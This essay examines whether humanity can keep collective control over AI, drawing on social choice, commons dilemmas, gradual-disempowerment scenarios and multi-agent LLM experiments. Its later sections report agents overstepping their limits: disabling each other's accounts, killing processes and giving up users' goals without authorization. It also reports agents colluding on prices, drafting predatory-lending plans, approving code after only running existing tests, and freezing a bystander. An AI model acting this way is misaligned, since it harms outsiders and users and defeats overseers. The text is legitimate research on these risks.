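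This is good evidence that governments present the Council as an agent, but weaker evidence that the Council can pursue a goal. Each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and Cupać grants that the members are deeply divided and share little vision. Neorealist scholars regard international organizations as mere arenas in which states compete, whereas Cupać holds that the Council's agency is lasting and doesn't depend on its independence from the states. Even if Cupać is right, a body that can't adopt a position when its most powerful members disagree will often be unable to act on the questions where control matters most.

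The UN as a whole has sometimes set goals in humanity's name, such as the Millennium Development Goals and the Sustainable Development Goals, which Chin and colleagues mention. They suggest that the slowness of setting goals this way may be an advantage when AI influences which goals are chosen. But a written goal meets only one of List's conditions, and most of the power to act on it remains with the member states.

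Humanity as a whole is further from being an agent. It has no central authority, stated objectives or designed control loop, and Chin and colleagues write that its goals emerge as billions of people interact through culture, markets and competing ideas. It therefore falls short of List's conditions for agency, since nobody's findings count as humanity's beliefs, nobody's plans count as its goals, and no organization connects the two to action. The UN goals and the ozone treaty are partial exceptions, but states negotiated both.

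Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that a group can have abilities without being an agent, so humanity could have them even if it isn't one. On this account, a group is able to produce an outcome if each member can play a part in some pattern of behaviour that would secure it robustly, rather than by a fluke. Fifty random philosophers can each throw a dart at a board, but they aren't able, as a group, to all hit the bull's-eye tonight, because they would succeed only by luck. Humanity is able to make the Earth uninhabitable, although no individual could do it and nobody has to intend it.

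According to Collins, humanity can't make decisions. Suppose that every person alive resolved to slow the spread of AI. Each would control only their own resolution, and there would be no shared rule for combining those resolutions into a decision by humanity. In other work, Collins treats a group-level procedure for making decisions as necessary for collective agency, and argues that states have one. If people committed themselves to such a procedure for the whole world, they would therefore create an agent that doesn't exist now.

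### Three readings of "humanity in control"

If humanity isn't an agent, the demand that "humanity should stay in control of AI" may be confused, depending on what we take it to mean.

On the *agent reading*, humanity is in control if it forms goals as a group and carries them out. But a world government run by a small council could have consistent goals and pursue them efficiently while giving everybody else no say. That government would be a very powerful group agent, so having a global agent is not enough for collective control. It also doesn't seem necessary, because people could steer the world's course through several states that cooperate.

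On the *responsiveness reading*, humanity is in control if outcomes follow what people want. This needs no central authority. Collins gives the example of people who standardize the price of milk by buying and selling it, though few of them think about the market as a whole. The grid cycle is a hard case for this reading because, whatever the outcome, a majority wants a different one.

Responsiveness also doesn't show whether people's wants shaped the outcomes or the reverse. Großmann calls it *performative target shift* when an AI system changes the preferences by which people later judge it. For example, people might grow used to AI systems that run public life and come to want exactly what the systems provide. Outcomes would then match people's wants perfectly, but partly because the systems had changed those wants.

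On the *contestation reading*, humanity is in control if people can challenge what happens and reverse it. This explains what is wrong with the council that ignores everybody, since nobody can overrule it. It also gives some protection against changed preferences, because those who notice the change can object while others still listen. But the grid voters could replace full delegation with none, none with partial, and partial with full, and then start over. Every reversal would succeed, but the country would never keep a policy long enough to achieve anything with it.

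A right to reverse a decision can also outlast the ability to do so. Suppose AI has run the grid for thirty years. The law still allows the assembly to take back control at any time, but the last human operators have retired and nobody has trained new ones, so people could not run the grid themselves.

Collective control here means the ability to set, revise and reliably reach goals. This is closest to the contestation reading, but it also requires that people can stick to a goal for a while and that they keep the practical means of changing it. The standard is demanding, but states and agreements between states could meet it without turning humanity into a single agent.

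### Whether humanity ever had control to lose

Chin and colleagues report an objection, which they trace to a 2021 work by Lee, that humanity cannot lose control because it never had it. The objection has considerable force, since no one chose the Industrial Revolution on humanity's behalf. If control requires humanity to be an agent, and humanity has never been one, then AI has no such control to take away. Yet Chin and colleagues also write that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history, which is hard to reconcile with their description of goals that nobody sets.

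One reply is that control comes in degrees, as Chin and colleagues stress. Collins's account of ability makes this more precise. A group is more able to bring something about if its members' efforts would succeed across a wider range of circumstances. By that measure, East Germans may have been more able to bring down the Berlin Wall in 1989 than in 1969. Similarly, humanity might have had a little control over its course in the past and might have less in the future.

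Treating control as a matter of degree answers the objection, but it gives no reason to expect a loss. If humanity has so far had only a little control, there is plenty of room for faithful AI to increase it, for example by helping people notice problems sooner and coordinate their responses. Evidence is needed to determine whether control is rising or falling.

The other reply is that people may be able to reverse a course that nobody chose. Chin and colleagues describe how Christianity spread in Rome in the third century. During the Plague of Cyprian, Christians cared for the sick while others abandoned them, and according to this account, more people took up the religion when they saw the results. The change was slow and nobody directed it, yet a society had replaced some of its goals. Chin and colleagues warn that, in the extreme, a loss of control could be irreversible and could erode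 people's capacity to set goals at all. Even people who had never chosen their course as a group would then be worse off, because they could no longer change it.

I find no need for humanity to be an agent in this second reply, which makes it the stronger one.

The argument needs evidence that delegation would be hard to undo, because anyone who owns a faithful AI can order it to stop. The difficulty would have to come from something else, such as people losing the skills to do the work themselves, or rivals continuing to delegate.

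### Deliberation with and without AI

The grid cycle depends on bloc 3 ranking partial delegation last. The options have a natural order, from no delegation through partial to full. Blocs 1 and 2 each have a favourite point on that scale and like an option less the further it lies from that point in either direction. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences on the same scale, majority voting never cycles, and the middle voter's favourite option wins.

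Suppose the blocs talk, and engineers convince bloc 3 that people and AI can safely share control of a grid. Bloc 3 still ranks no delegation first, but now ranks partial delegation second and full delegation last. Partial delegation then beats full delegation with the votes of blocs 2 and 3, and beats no delegation with the votes of blocs 1 and 2. The blocs still disagree just as much about which option is best, but they now all see the question as how much to delegate.

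Deliberation offers a serious answer to Riker's pessimism. The political theorist David Miller suggested in 1992 that it could make preferences single-peaked, and List and John Dryzek later argued that it can help even when it falls short of that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2013 study by List and colleagues found that deliberation sometimes has this effect. But List and Pettit note a rival line of research on groups that become more polarized as they talk.

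AI might make good deliberation cheaper and more common. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might accept. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that participants in a large British study rated its statements above those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that participants also found the machine's statements more impartial.

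AI can also help before a discussion begins. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a contested policy, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. A language model then rated the quality of the discussions, including how well people justified their views and how respectful they were. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups, and the benefit was clearest where group members disagreed. These scores do not measure whether the group's preferences became easier to combine.

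Results for decisions are less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real donations, $7,200 in total, among charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator and said it made discussions more inclusive, though measures of participation showed no improvement. Each discussion lasted only five minutes and used small models from 2025, so better systems with more time might increase agreement more. They might also be better at steering people who trust them, which would weaken the group's control over its own decision.

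*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares conversations with language models to deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue with one another after receiving balanced information. Across 4,088 American participants, it finds no evidence that the AI conversations reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, whereas the deliberative polls did. Perhaps people need to hear from other people, not only from a well-informed AI, before their views begin to converge.

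Scale is another obstacle. *Habermolt* points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, much as faithful AIs would. These representatives could debate at any length. But if bloc 3's representative is persuaded to rank partial delegation second while its voters still rank it last, it no longer votes as they would. If it keeps to their ranking, the cycle returns. The voters could read the arguments and change their own minds, but that would take the attention the representatives were meant to save.

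## Commons problems and market outcomes that nobody chose

People who agree on what they want for their society can still ruin it through their separate actions. The first bridge premise, that interactions are harmless, rules this out. Economists have long studied such failures, and the standard example is about cattle.

In 1832 the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked why the cattle on common pastures were "so puny and stunted". His answer, according to the economics website Econlib, was that a herdsman who adds an animal to a full pasture keeps the whole gain, while all the herdsmen share the loss. Hardin (1968) made the argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, putting the herdsman's gain from adding an animal at nearly +1 and his share of the damage at "only a fraction of −1".

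Taken literally, those numbers make the extra animal harmless overall, since the total gain and the total loss cancel out. There is a tragedy only if the total loss is larger. Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and adding a cow brings its owner a gain of 1 but causes a loss of 2 in grass, shared equally by all ten. The owner loses 0.2 and comes out 0.8 ahead, while the other nine lose 1.8 between them. All ten can make the same calculation, and if each adds a cow, each gains 1 and loses 2.

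This is a *commons problem*, in which each party does best by overusing something shared, but all end up worse off. None of the herdsmen needs to be stupid or badly informed for this to happen. Hardin extended the argument to pollution, where people put something harmful into shared air or water instead of taking something useful out. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which includes taxes, fines and parking meters. Some communities have escaped the problem by making their own rules.

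### A hundred firms and their human reviewers

Imagine 100 firms that use faithful AI to set prices, place orders and approve loans. Each firm can have people review these decisions, which costs it 3 a year. Each firm that goes without review adds 0.1 a year to every firm's costs, including its own, perhaps because fast, unreviewed decisions make the whole market more prone to sudden failures.

If $m$ of the other firms have dropped review, a firm's payoff is

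$$\text{keep: } -3 - 0.1m \qquad\qquad \text{drop: } -0.1(m+1).$$

Dropping review is better by 2.9, whatever $m$ is. So every firm drops it, and each ends up with −10, which is 7 worse than the −3 each would have had if all had kept review. This is a *prisoner's dilemma* with many players, in which each player has a choice that is best whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off when all make that choice than when none do.

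Giving every firm a better AI would not change the payoffs, even if each AI carried out its firm's decisions more faithfully. When a firm asks whether to drop review, its AI correctly answers that the firm would gain 2.9. The AI might add that the industry is heading for a loss of 7 per firm, but a single firm can do little with that information, because dropping review adds only 0.1 to its own losses.

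Better AI could also change the payoffs by making review unnecessary. If unreviewed decisions became so reliable that each firm that dropped review imposed a loss of only 0.02 on every firm, then if they all dropped it, each would lose 2. That is less than the 3 each pays for reviewers, so they would all be right to drop review. The dilemma therefore arises only if review prevents harm that an AI's faithfulness to its own firm doesn't prevent, such as harm from decisions that suit the firm but hurt its neighbours, or from chain reactions between many firms' systems.

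In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) asked how small a group could be and still gain by restraining itself when no one else did. In the review game, the smallest such group is 31 firms. If 31 firms keep review and 69 drop it, the 31 get −9.9 each, slightly better than the −10 they would get if all 100 dropped it. The other 69 get −6.9 each, and any one of the 31 would still gain 2.9 by leaving the group.

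If a larger group of 71 firms commits to review, the 29 outside get −2.9 each, compared with −3 if they all joined. They therefore have no reason to join, even as a block, unless the 71 can credibly threaten to give up review themselves.

### When the dilemma disappears

In this example, a firm that drops review causes 10 in total harm but bears only a hundredth of it. If it bore more than 3, it would keep review out of self-interest. Liability law could make it bear that much, and so could a more concentrated industry, because with three firms and the same total harm, each would bear about 3.3. The dilemma also doesn't arise for a bank that would mostly lose its own money on unreviewed loans.

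The game also treats the decision as a one-time choice. Suppose instead that the firms decide every year, and that all of them abandon review for good once one does. The first firm to drop review then gains 2.9 once and loses 7 in every later year, so a patient firm keeps its reviewers. Faithful AI might help by quickly detecting which firms have stopped. But the threat is awkward with 100 firms, because punishing one offender would hurt them all.

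Another assumption is that the harm falls on the firms. If it fell on the public instead, the firms would have no shared interest in review, and if they could coordinate perfectly, they would agree to drop it.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how firms that harm the public could also harm themselves. In its model, similar firms each choose what fraction of their workers to replace with AI. Laid-off workers buy less, and they are also the firms' customers. A firm that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the lost demand, and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for the firms as a group, even if it foresees the result. If every task is equally easy to automate, the firms replace their entire workforces, although restraint would raise all their profits.

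The size of this effect depends on how much of their lost income workers recover through new jobs or transfers. If they recovered all of it, the problem would go away. The model's remedy is a tax on automation equal to the lost demand that the automating firm doesn't bear. (Whether firms could bargain their way out of problems like the review game is a separate question.)

### Races, failed coordination and ratchets

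People often use "race" or "race to the bottom" for any situation where competition has a bad outcome. This hides important differences, because a remedy for one kind of problem can be useless for another.

In a *race*, a step is worth taking because it puts a party ahead of its rivals. Schelling's example is ice hockey around 1970, when many players refused to wear helmets even after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a terrible head injury. Some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. But if everyone plays bareheaded, they all run the risk without gaining an advantage. One player told *Newsweek* that if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind."

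Dropping review could work in the same way if it made a firm faster and let it take customers from slower firms. The advantage would vanish once rivals caught up. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure on firms with close human oversight. The pressure on the last careful firms would grow as others dropped review, whereas in the review game the temptation stays at 2.9 throughout.

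A *coordination failure* is much easier to fix. Suppose insurers offer a discount worth 5 to firms with human review, but only once at least half of the firms have it, because until then the insurers lack the data to price the risk. A firm is 2.1 better off keeping review than dropping it if every other firm has it, but loses 2.9 by introducing it if no other firm does. Universal review and no review are therefore both stable, and all 100 firms prefer universal review.

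A single trusted announcement that everyone will introduce review on Monday would be enough, since no firm would then want to back out. Schelling distinguishes improvements like this, which people keep up once they expect others to, from those that need enforcement. Faithful AI advisers should be very good at bringing about the first kind, because they could confirm with each other that every firm was ready. In the original review game, all 100 firms might respond to the same announcement with sincere-sounding promises and still not introduce review.

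A *ratchet* is a series of steps that each make sense at the time and are hard to undo. It can trap even a principal who has no rivals. Suppose the firms drop review, the reviewers find other work and nobody trains new ones. Years later the firms can enforce an agreement to bring review back, but rebuilding the departments costs each of them 20. The agreement is worth 7 a year to each firm, so each would recover its money in under three years, but a board that looks only one year ahead will refuse.

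Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process that can begin before AI takes over any work. If people expect AI to do a job soon, they stop learning it and firms stop training them, which makes the switch to AI more likely. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models the link between skill and delegation mathematically and proves that AI assistance can bring short-term gains but long-term losses. The model also has a tipping point, so similar starting positions on either side of it can lead to different outcomes.

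*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the idea to government. In its account, institutions come to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more to AI. People's abilities then decline until they can't contest what AI does, and the loss becomes irreversible. Each step is plausible but needs its own evidence, particularly the claim of irreversibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI and temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. A firm that keeps a few human reviewers practised may depend heavily on AI and still be able to return to human review.

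### Segregation that nobody asked for

In the review game every firm can foresee the harm, but people can also produce a pattern that none of them has thought about. Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) showed this with a model that anyone can run on a tabletop.

Thomas Schelling placed 35 stars and 35 zeros along a line in random order. Each symbol stood for a person who wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own kind. At first 26 of the 70 people were dissatisfied. They took turns moving to the nearest place that met their demand, which made some others dissatisfied, and those people moved too. After two rounds everyone was content, but the line now consisted of six solid blocks. About 81% of people's neighbours were of their own kind, though nobody had asked for more than half. A two-dimensional version on a board of 208 squares gave similar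 results.

The residents have all the individual control the model allows, since each can move to the nearest acceptable place. A faithful AI that searched for homes for each resident would only speed up the sorting. Yet alternating stars and zeros would also satisfy everyone, since half of each resident's neighbours would be of each kind. Residents don't find that pattern because nobody in the model looks ahead to what the others will do. AI advisers that could look ahead and plan together might find it. Schelling also found that when one group was small, limiting how far people could move let everyone reach an acceptable neighbourhood with less travelling.

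In *Tipping and Residential Segregation*, Zhang (2011) reaches a stronger result with a related model. Every agent prefers a mixed neighbourhood, but complete segregation still prevails almost all of the time because mixed areas tip into segregation far more easily than segregated areas tip back.

These models show what can happen, but they are poor evidence about why American cities are segregated. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a set of notes that admires the model, says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation in America began. Schelling himself set aside organized discrimination and income differences, and accepted that his mechanism might matter less than either.

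Outcomes that nobody planned can also be good. In an earlier paper, Schelling (1969) mentions an "unseen hand" of comparative advantage that may sort people usefully, and the coffee supply described by Kulveit and colleagues works with nobody in charge. Sometimes a good result depends on a group's failure to cooperate. Bakers who compete on price would all earn more if they all charged more, so they face a prisoner's dilemma, but their competition gives customers cheap bread. Schelling warns that the people trying to escape such a dilemma may be "conspirators organizing a monopoly". AI systems that are very good at helping firms cooperate could therefore make the public worse off.

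### Companies that trade with one another

Andrew Critch applied this kind of thinking to AI in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In its main scenario, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Together they come to cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The companies replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

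People hardly object at first, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and it is hard to bring a legal case against firms that keep lowering prices. By the time people realize that the companies are working against humanity's long-term survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

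Critch tells the story three times. In the second version, companies automate engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the stricter countries give way. The same competitive pressure leads all three versions to the same outcome. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if the person in front changes or someone wanders off for a while. On this view, fixing or shutting down one AI system or one company may achieve little, because another will take over its role.

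Part of the disaster in this scenario comes from ordinary misalignment, so it is not a clean test of a world with faithful AI. Critch says the companies' real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters left over from training. Companies that pursue such objectives against their owners' wishes don't have faithful AI. Critch also grants that races between companies don't always go to the bottom, citing policy research that found precedents for races "to the top and middle" and expects competition to work differently in different industries.

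At least the first half of the story could happen with faithful AI. A board asks its AI to consult it less often because rival companies are moving faster. The AI warns that the board will lose track of its decisions, then does as it is told. The companies are in a race in which every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but none does so alone.

The second half is much harder to believe under the same assumption. The companies' owners need water and oxygen, and their AI systems would use the companies' wealth to secure them if asked. Governments would also have faithful AI advisers, and a strong reason to act on a warning that everyone was about to die. Serving human owners also need not make a company hopelessly uncompetitive. Suppose a company pays out 5% of its returns, its rivals pay out 1%, and all of them earn the same rate on what they reinvest. By the time the typical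 rival has grown 10,000-fold, the company has grown about 6,900-fold.

Waiting for human approval could cost a company far more than that, if its rivals make thousands of decisions in the meantime. So competition might leave people well provided for while removing them from most decisions. This outcome would be less dramatic than Critch's, but people would still lose control.

### Whether people would resist

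Stories of gradual loss can make people seem oddly passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes this his main criticism of Kulveit and colleagues and of similar scenarios. He argues that these scenarios include only feedback loops that make things worse and leave out the ways societies push back. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight over it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America bargained collectively and went on strike to demand protection from AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are now often skilled professionals, who may organize better than the Luddites did.

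Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions. Predictions of disaster can also be self-defeating. If enough people expect AI to take over, their reaction may change its course before that happens. Jedlička calls such a change a "social singularity".

The critique is strong against any claim that the process will be smooth or its end fixed, but less convincing as a charge that Kulveit and colleagues overlook resistance altogether. They consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of those profits on shaping policy and public opinion. They discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural resistance, and they think intervention is still possible. They also see a danger in the differences between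 countries, which Jedlička emphasizes, because a country that holds AI back may lose ground to countries that don't.

The deeper disagreement is about leverage. Strikes hurt employers who need workers, and revolts succeed partly because soldiers may refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both kinds of pressure. If they are right, resistance has its best chance early, while companies and governments still depend on people. Jedlička's examples come from periods of such dependence, so they can't show that resistance would work after it ends. Still, protesters with faithful AI could organize far more easily than the Luddites did, although the police would have faithful AI too.

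Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that past societies' success in correcting their course does not guarantee future success. He also says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

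## Experiments with groups of AI agents

In the theoretical models of pastures, reviewers and segregated neighbourhoods, the modeller chose how the players behaved. Researchers can now use AI agents as the players. These are language models that act over many steps by sending messages, writing code or making moves in a game. Many experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether agents that behave well alone still behave well in groups.

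### A consultancy staffed by AI

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams built from the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agent or team wrote a business proposal for a client. One client was a bank that wanted to earn 25% more from consumer lending. Its most profitable customers were often poor households and minority communities that kept extending their loans. The other two tasks were software projects: a news recommender that got more views if it promoted misinformation, and a hospital policy that saved money if it left some sepsis patients untreated. A language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using the principles the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

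With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents did. In the bank task, one agent working alone refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested financial education instead. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 out of 7 for ethics. A team recommended concentrating on zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the bank against regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72.

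Shen and colleagues trace much of the difference to how teams split up work. A single agent sees the whole problem, while a team member that only forecasts revenue or searches the web sees a small part of it and tends to ignore any constraint missing from its instructions. Some team members raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without looking further.

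Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default". How well this holds depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the hospital task, but it stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap, in one case because the single agents already scored badly. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

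The study is better evidence about harm to third parties than about disobedience, because the teams gave the client more of what it asked for than the single agents did. The people who stood to lose were borrowers, readers and patients, and no AI represented them. The developer's principles had given these outsiders some protection, and dividing the work weakened it.

### Groups that drift from their members' leanings

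De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler situation in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They repeatedly picked one agent from a group of 50, told it which of two opinions each of the others held, and asked which opinion it supported. The agents did not remember earlier rounds and were not told to agree. The experiments covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

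Two numbers describe the agents' behaviour well. Let $m$ be the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. An agent then chooses the first opinion with probability

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of its tendency to follow the majority and $h$ is its own bias. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time, so the group moves towards it. But if 95% of the group already holds the second opinion, an agent picks the first only 6% of the time, and the group stays where it is for a long time. If the bias rises to 0.3, the first opinion eventually wins from any starting point.

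With the model Gemma 3 27B, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues also temporarily added stubborn agents that never changed their minds. On how to classify gender, 35 stubborn agents switched the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 had only a temporary effect. De Marzo and colleagues warn that "small numbers" of manipulative agents can cause such a lasting change, but the 35 stubborn agents made up 41% of the enlarged group.

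"Misaligned" here means that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split. No human asked for either opinion, so the experiment can't show that the agents acted against anyone's wishes. The result matters more for proposals to have AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because if the representatives conform like this, their verdict could depend on which opinion happened to be ahead at the start. However, a representative that dropped its principal's view under pressure to conform would not be faithful.

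Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports that safety instructions can make groups of agents behave worse. The study varied how many agents in groups of ten had instructions to behave ethically. In English, more such agents reduced an index of harmful group behaviour by 1.84 standard deviations. In Japanese, they raised it by 0.77. Of 16 languages, eight showed the expected benefit and eight showed either no effect or harm. But the Japanese reversal depended on the model, and the agents were aligned only through sentences in a prompt, which is much weaker than training. The results are a good reason to test such instructions in every language where people will use them, but they are weak evidence about groups of well-trained agents.

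### Conflicting instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon treated one another as saboteurs and retaliated, for example by disabling each other's accounts or running scripts that kept killing each other's processes.

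Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, whereas 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents often apologized, cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to step in. This is encouraging for those who expect better AI to close the gap between individual and collective control. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents made peace by holding a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for, although nobody had authorized them to.

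Two other tests in the same work resemble familiar economic problems. In the first, agents sharing a job queue with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117. The second was a pricing game in which three to eight sellers had instructions to maximize their own profits. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's prices through the public listings when they didn't.

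Anthropic concludes that aligning individual agents does not naturally lead them to coordinate. The pricing game fits this conclusion poorly, because the sellers coordinated almost at once. They had an incentive to coordinate, and the customers, who would have paid higher prices as a result, had no part in the agreement.

### One assistant and one bystander

The closest laboratory case of the gap between individual and collective control is an experiment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025). It places a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and a new goal appears when they reach it. The assistant learns to help only the user.

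Yang and colleagues measure the bystander's influence as the mutual information between the bystander's next three moves and the state that follows, which is roughly how much the moves determine what happens. The bystander has two bits of influence if the moves lead reliably to four equally likely states, and none if every move leads to the same state. An assistant "disempowers" the bystander if this influence is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

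They trained assistants either to widen the range of states the user could bring about or to infer the user's goal and help reach it. Each row of the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Widens the user's options | Serves the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
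| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harms the bystander as a side effect of helping the user. In some layouts, it occupies the bystander's goal. In others, it leaves a box that traps the bystander in a corner, because moving the box wouldn't help the user. The 96% figure comes from assistants that freeze the bystander, probably because they treat the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal. Giving assistants more power doesn't always increase the harm, since those that widened the user's options did less damage when they could move any box.

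This experiment measures influence directly, and the harm comes from serving one person. The percentages still need care because the stated definition counts any drop, however small, so 96% is much stronger evidence than a figure near half. The random assistant is also an odd baseline because it may sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, in which case an assistant that leaves the box alone counts as taking influence away.

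The bystander also has no assistant, can't negotiate and doesn't adapt. If everyone had faithful AI, the bystander would have an assistant too. The two assistants might clear paths for both people, or they might compete for the boxes. The experiment doesn't measure what the two people could achieve together, either.

Training the assistant on the sum of both people's influence partly fixed this. Across 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user collected fewer rewards, so a buyer who cares only about their own results would choose the ordinary assistant. The same incentive leads the firms in the review game to drop their reviewers.

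### Shared funds and fisheries

According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups of language models failed to preserve a shared renewable resource, such as a fishery, in the 2024 test GovSim. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that models trained to reason at length became free riders, benefiting from a shared effort without contributing to it.

Newer models do better but still often fail. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) put groups of five agents in charge of a lake that could supply 50 units of fish per round, though each group needed only 35. Without shared laws, 52.5% of the groups across eight recent models lasted twelve rounds with nobody starving. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could barely feed everyone, 5% did.

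Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability $p$. At $p = 0.9$, a player who contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, keeps the other 20 if the rest do the same. A player who contributes nothing and so causes the group to miss the target can expect to keep only 4. It therefore makes sense for a selfish player to contribute if they expect the others to.

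Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every positive level of risk. But four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing achieved nothing, which a faithful delegate wouldn't do with its principal's money. The cooperation therefore seems to come partly from habit, and agents that followed their principals' interests more closely might cooperate less. When the prompt made clear that only the agent's own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

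Users may also switch to whichever AI earns the most. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for users who wanted either selfish or public-spirited behaviour, then let 512 simulated users copy more successful strategies. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low. In one of the games, contributors get back less in larger groups because each unit they contribute doubles in value and is then shared equally among all players. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, even though each player would get 2 units if all contributed, compared with 1 if none did.

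Huynh and colleagues find that a larger population can instead favour cooperation. The two results are compatible because Willis and colleagues increased the number of players who share one pot, whereas Huynh and colleagues kept six players in each group and increased the number of agents they could be compared with. Within a group, whoever contributes least ends up ahead of the others, even if the whole group does badly. With many groups, agents whose groups succeed can earn more than free riders whose groups fail, and at moderate and high risk the model that contributed exactly its share won.

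The agents in Willis and colleagues' games couldn't communicate or identify one another, which rules out the agreements that faithful AI is supposed to make easier. By contrast, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that delegating to artificial agents was beneficial in experiments where real people played a collective-risk game like Huynh and colleagues'. But the gains were very unequal, and most participants said they would rather play the game themselves.

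### A direct test

"Aligned" means something different in almost every study. Shen and colleagues use it to mean following a developer's principles, De Marzo and colleagues use it to mean matching a group's own default, and Willis and colleagues measure total payoffs. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes alignment with a task, with human values and with a particular user's preferences. In its example, AI systems for a charity, two governments and a transport company are all meant to deliver earthquake aid, but the parties they represent each want something different from the delivery.

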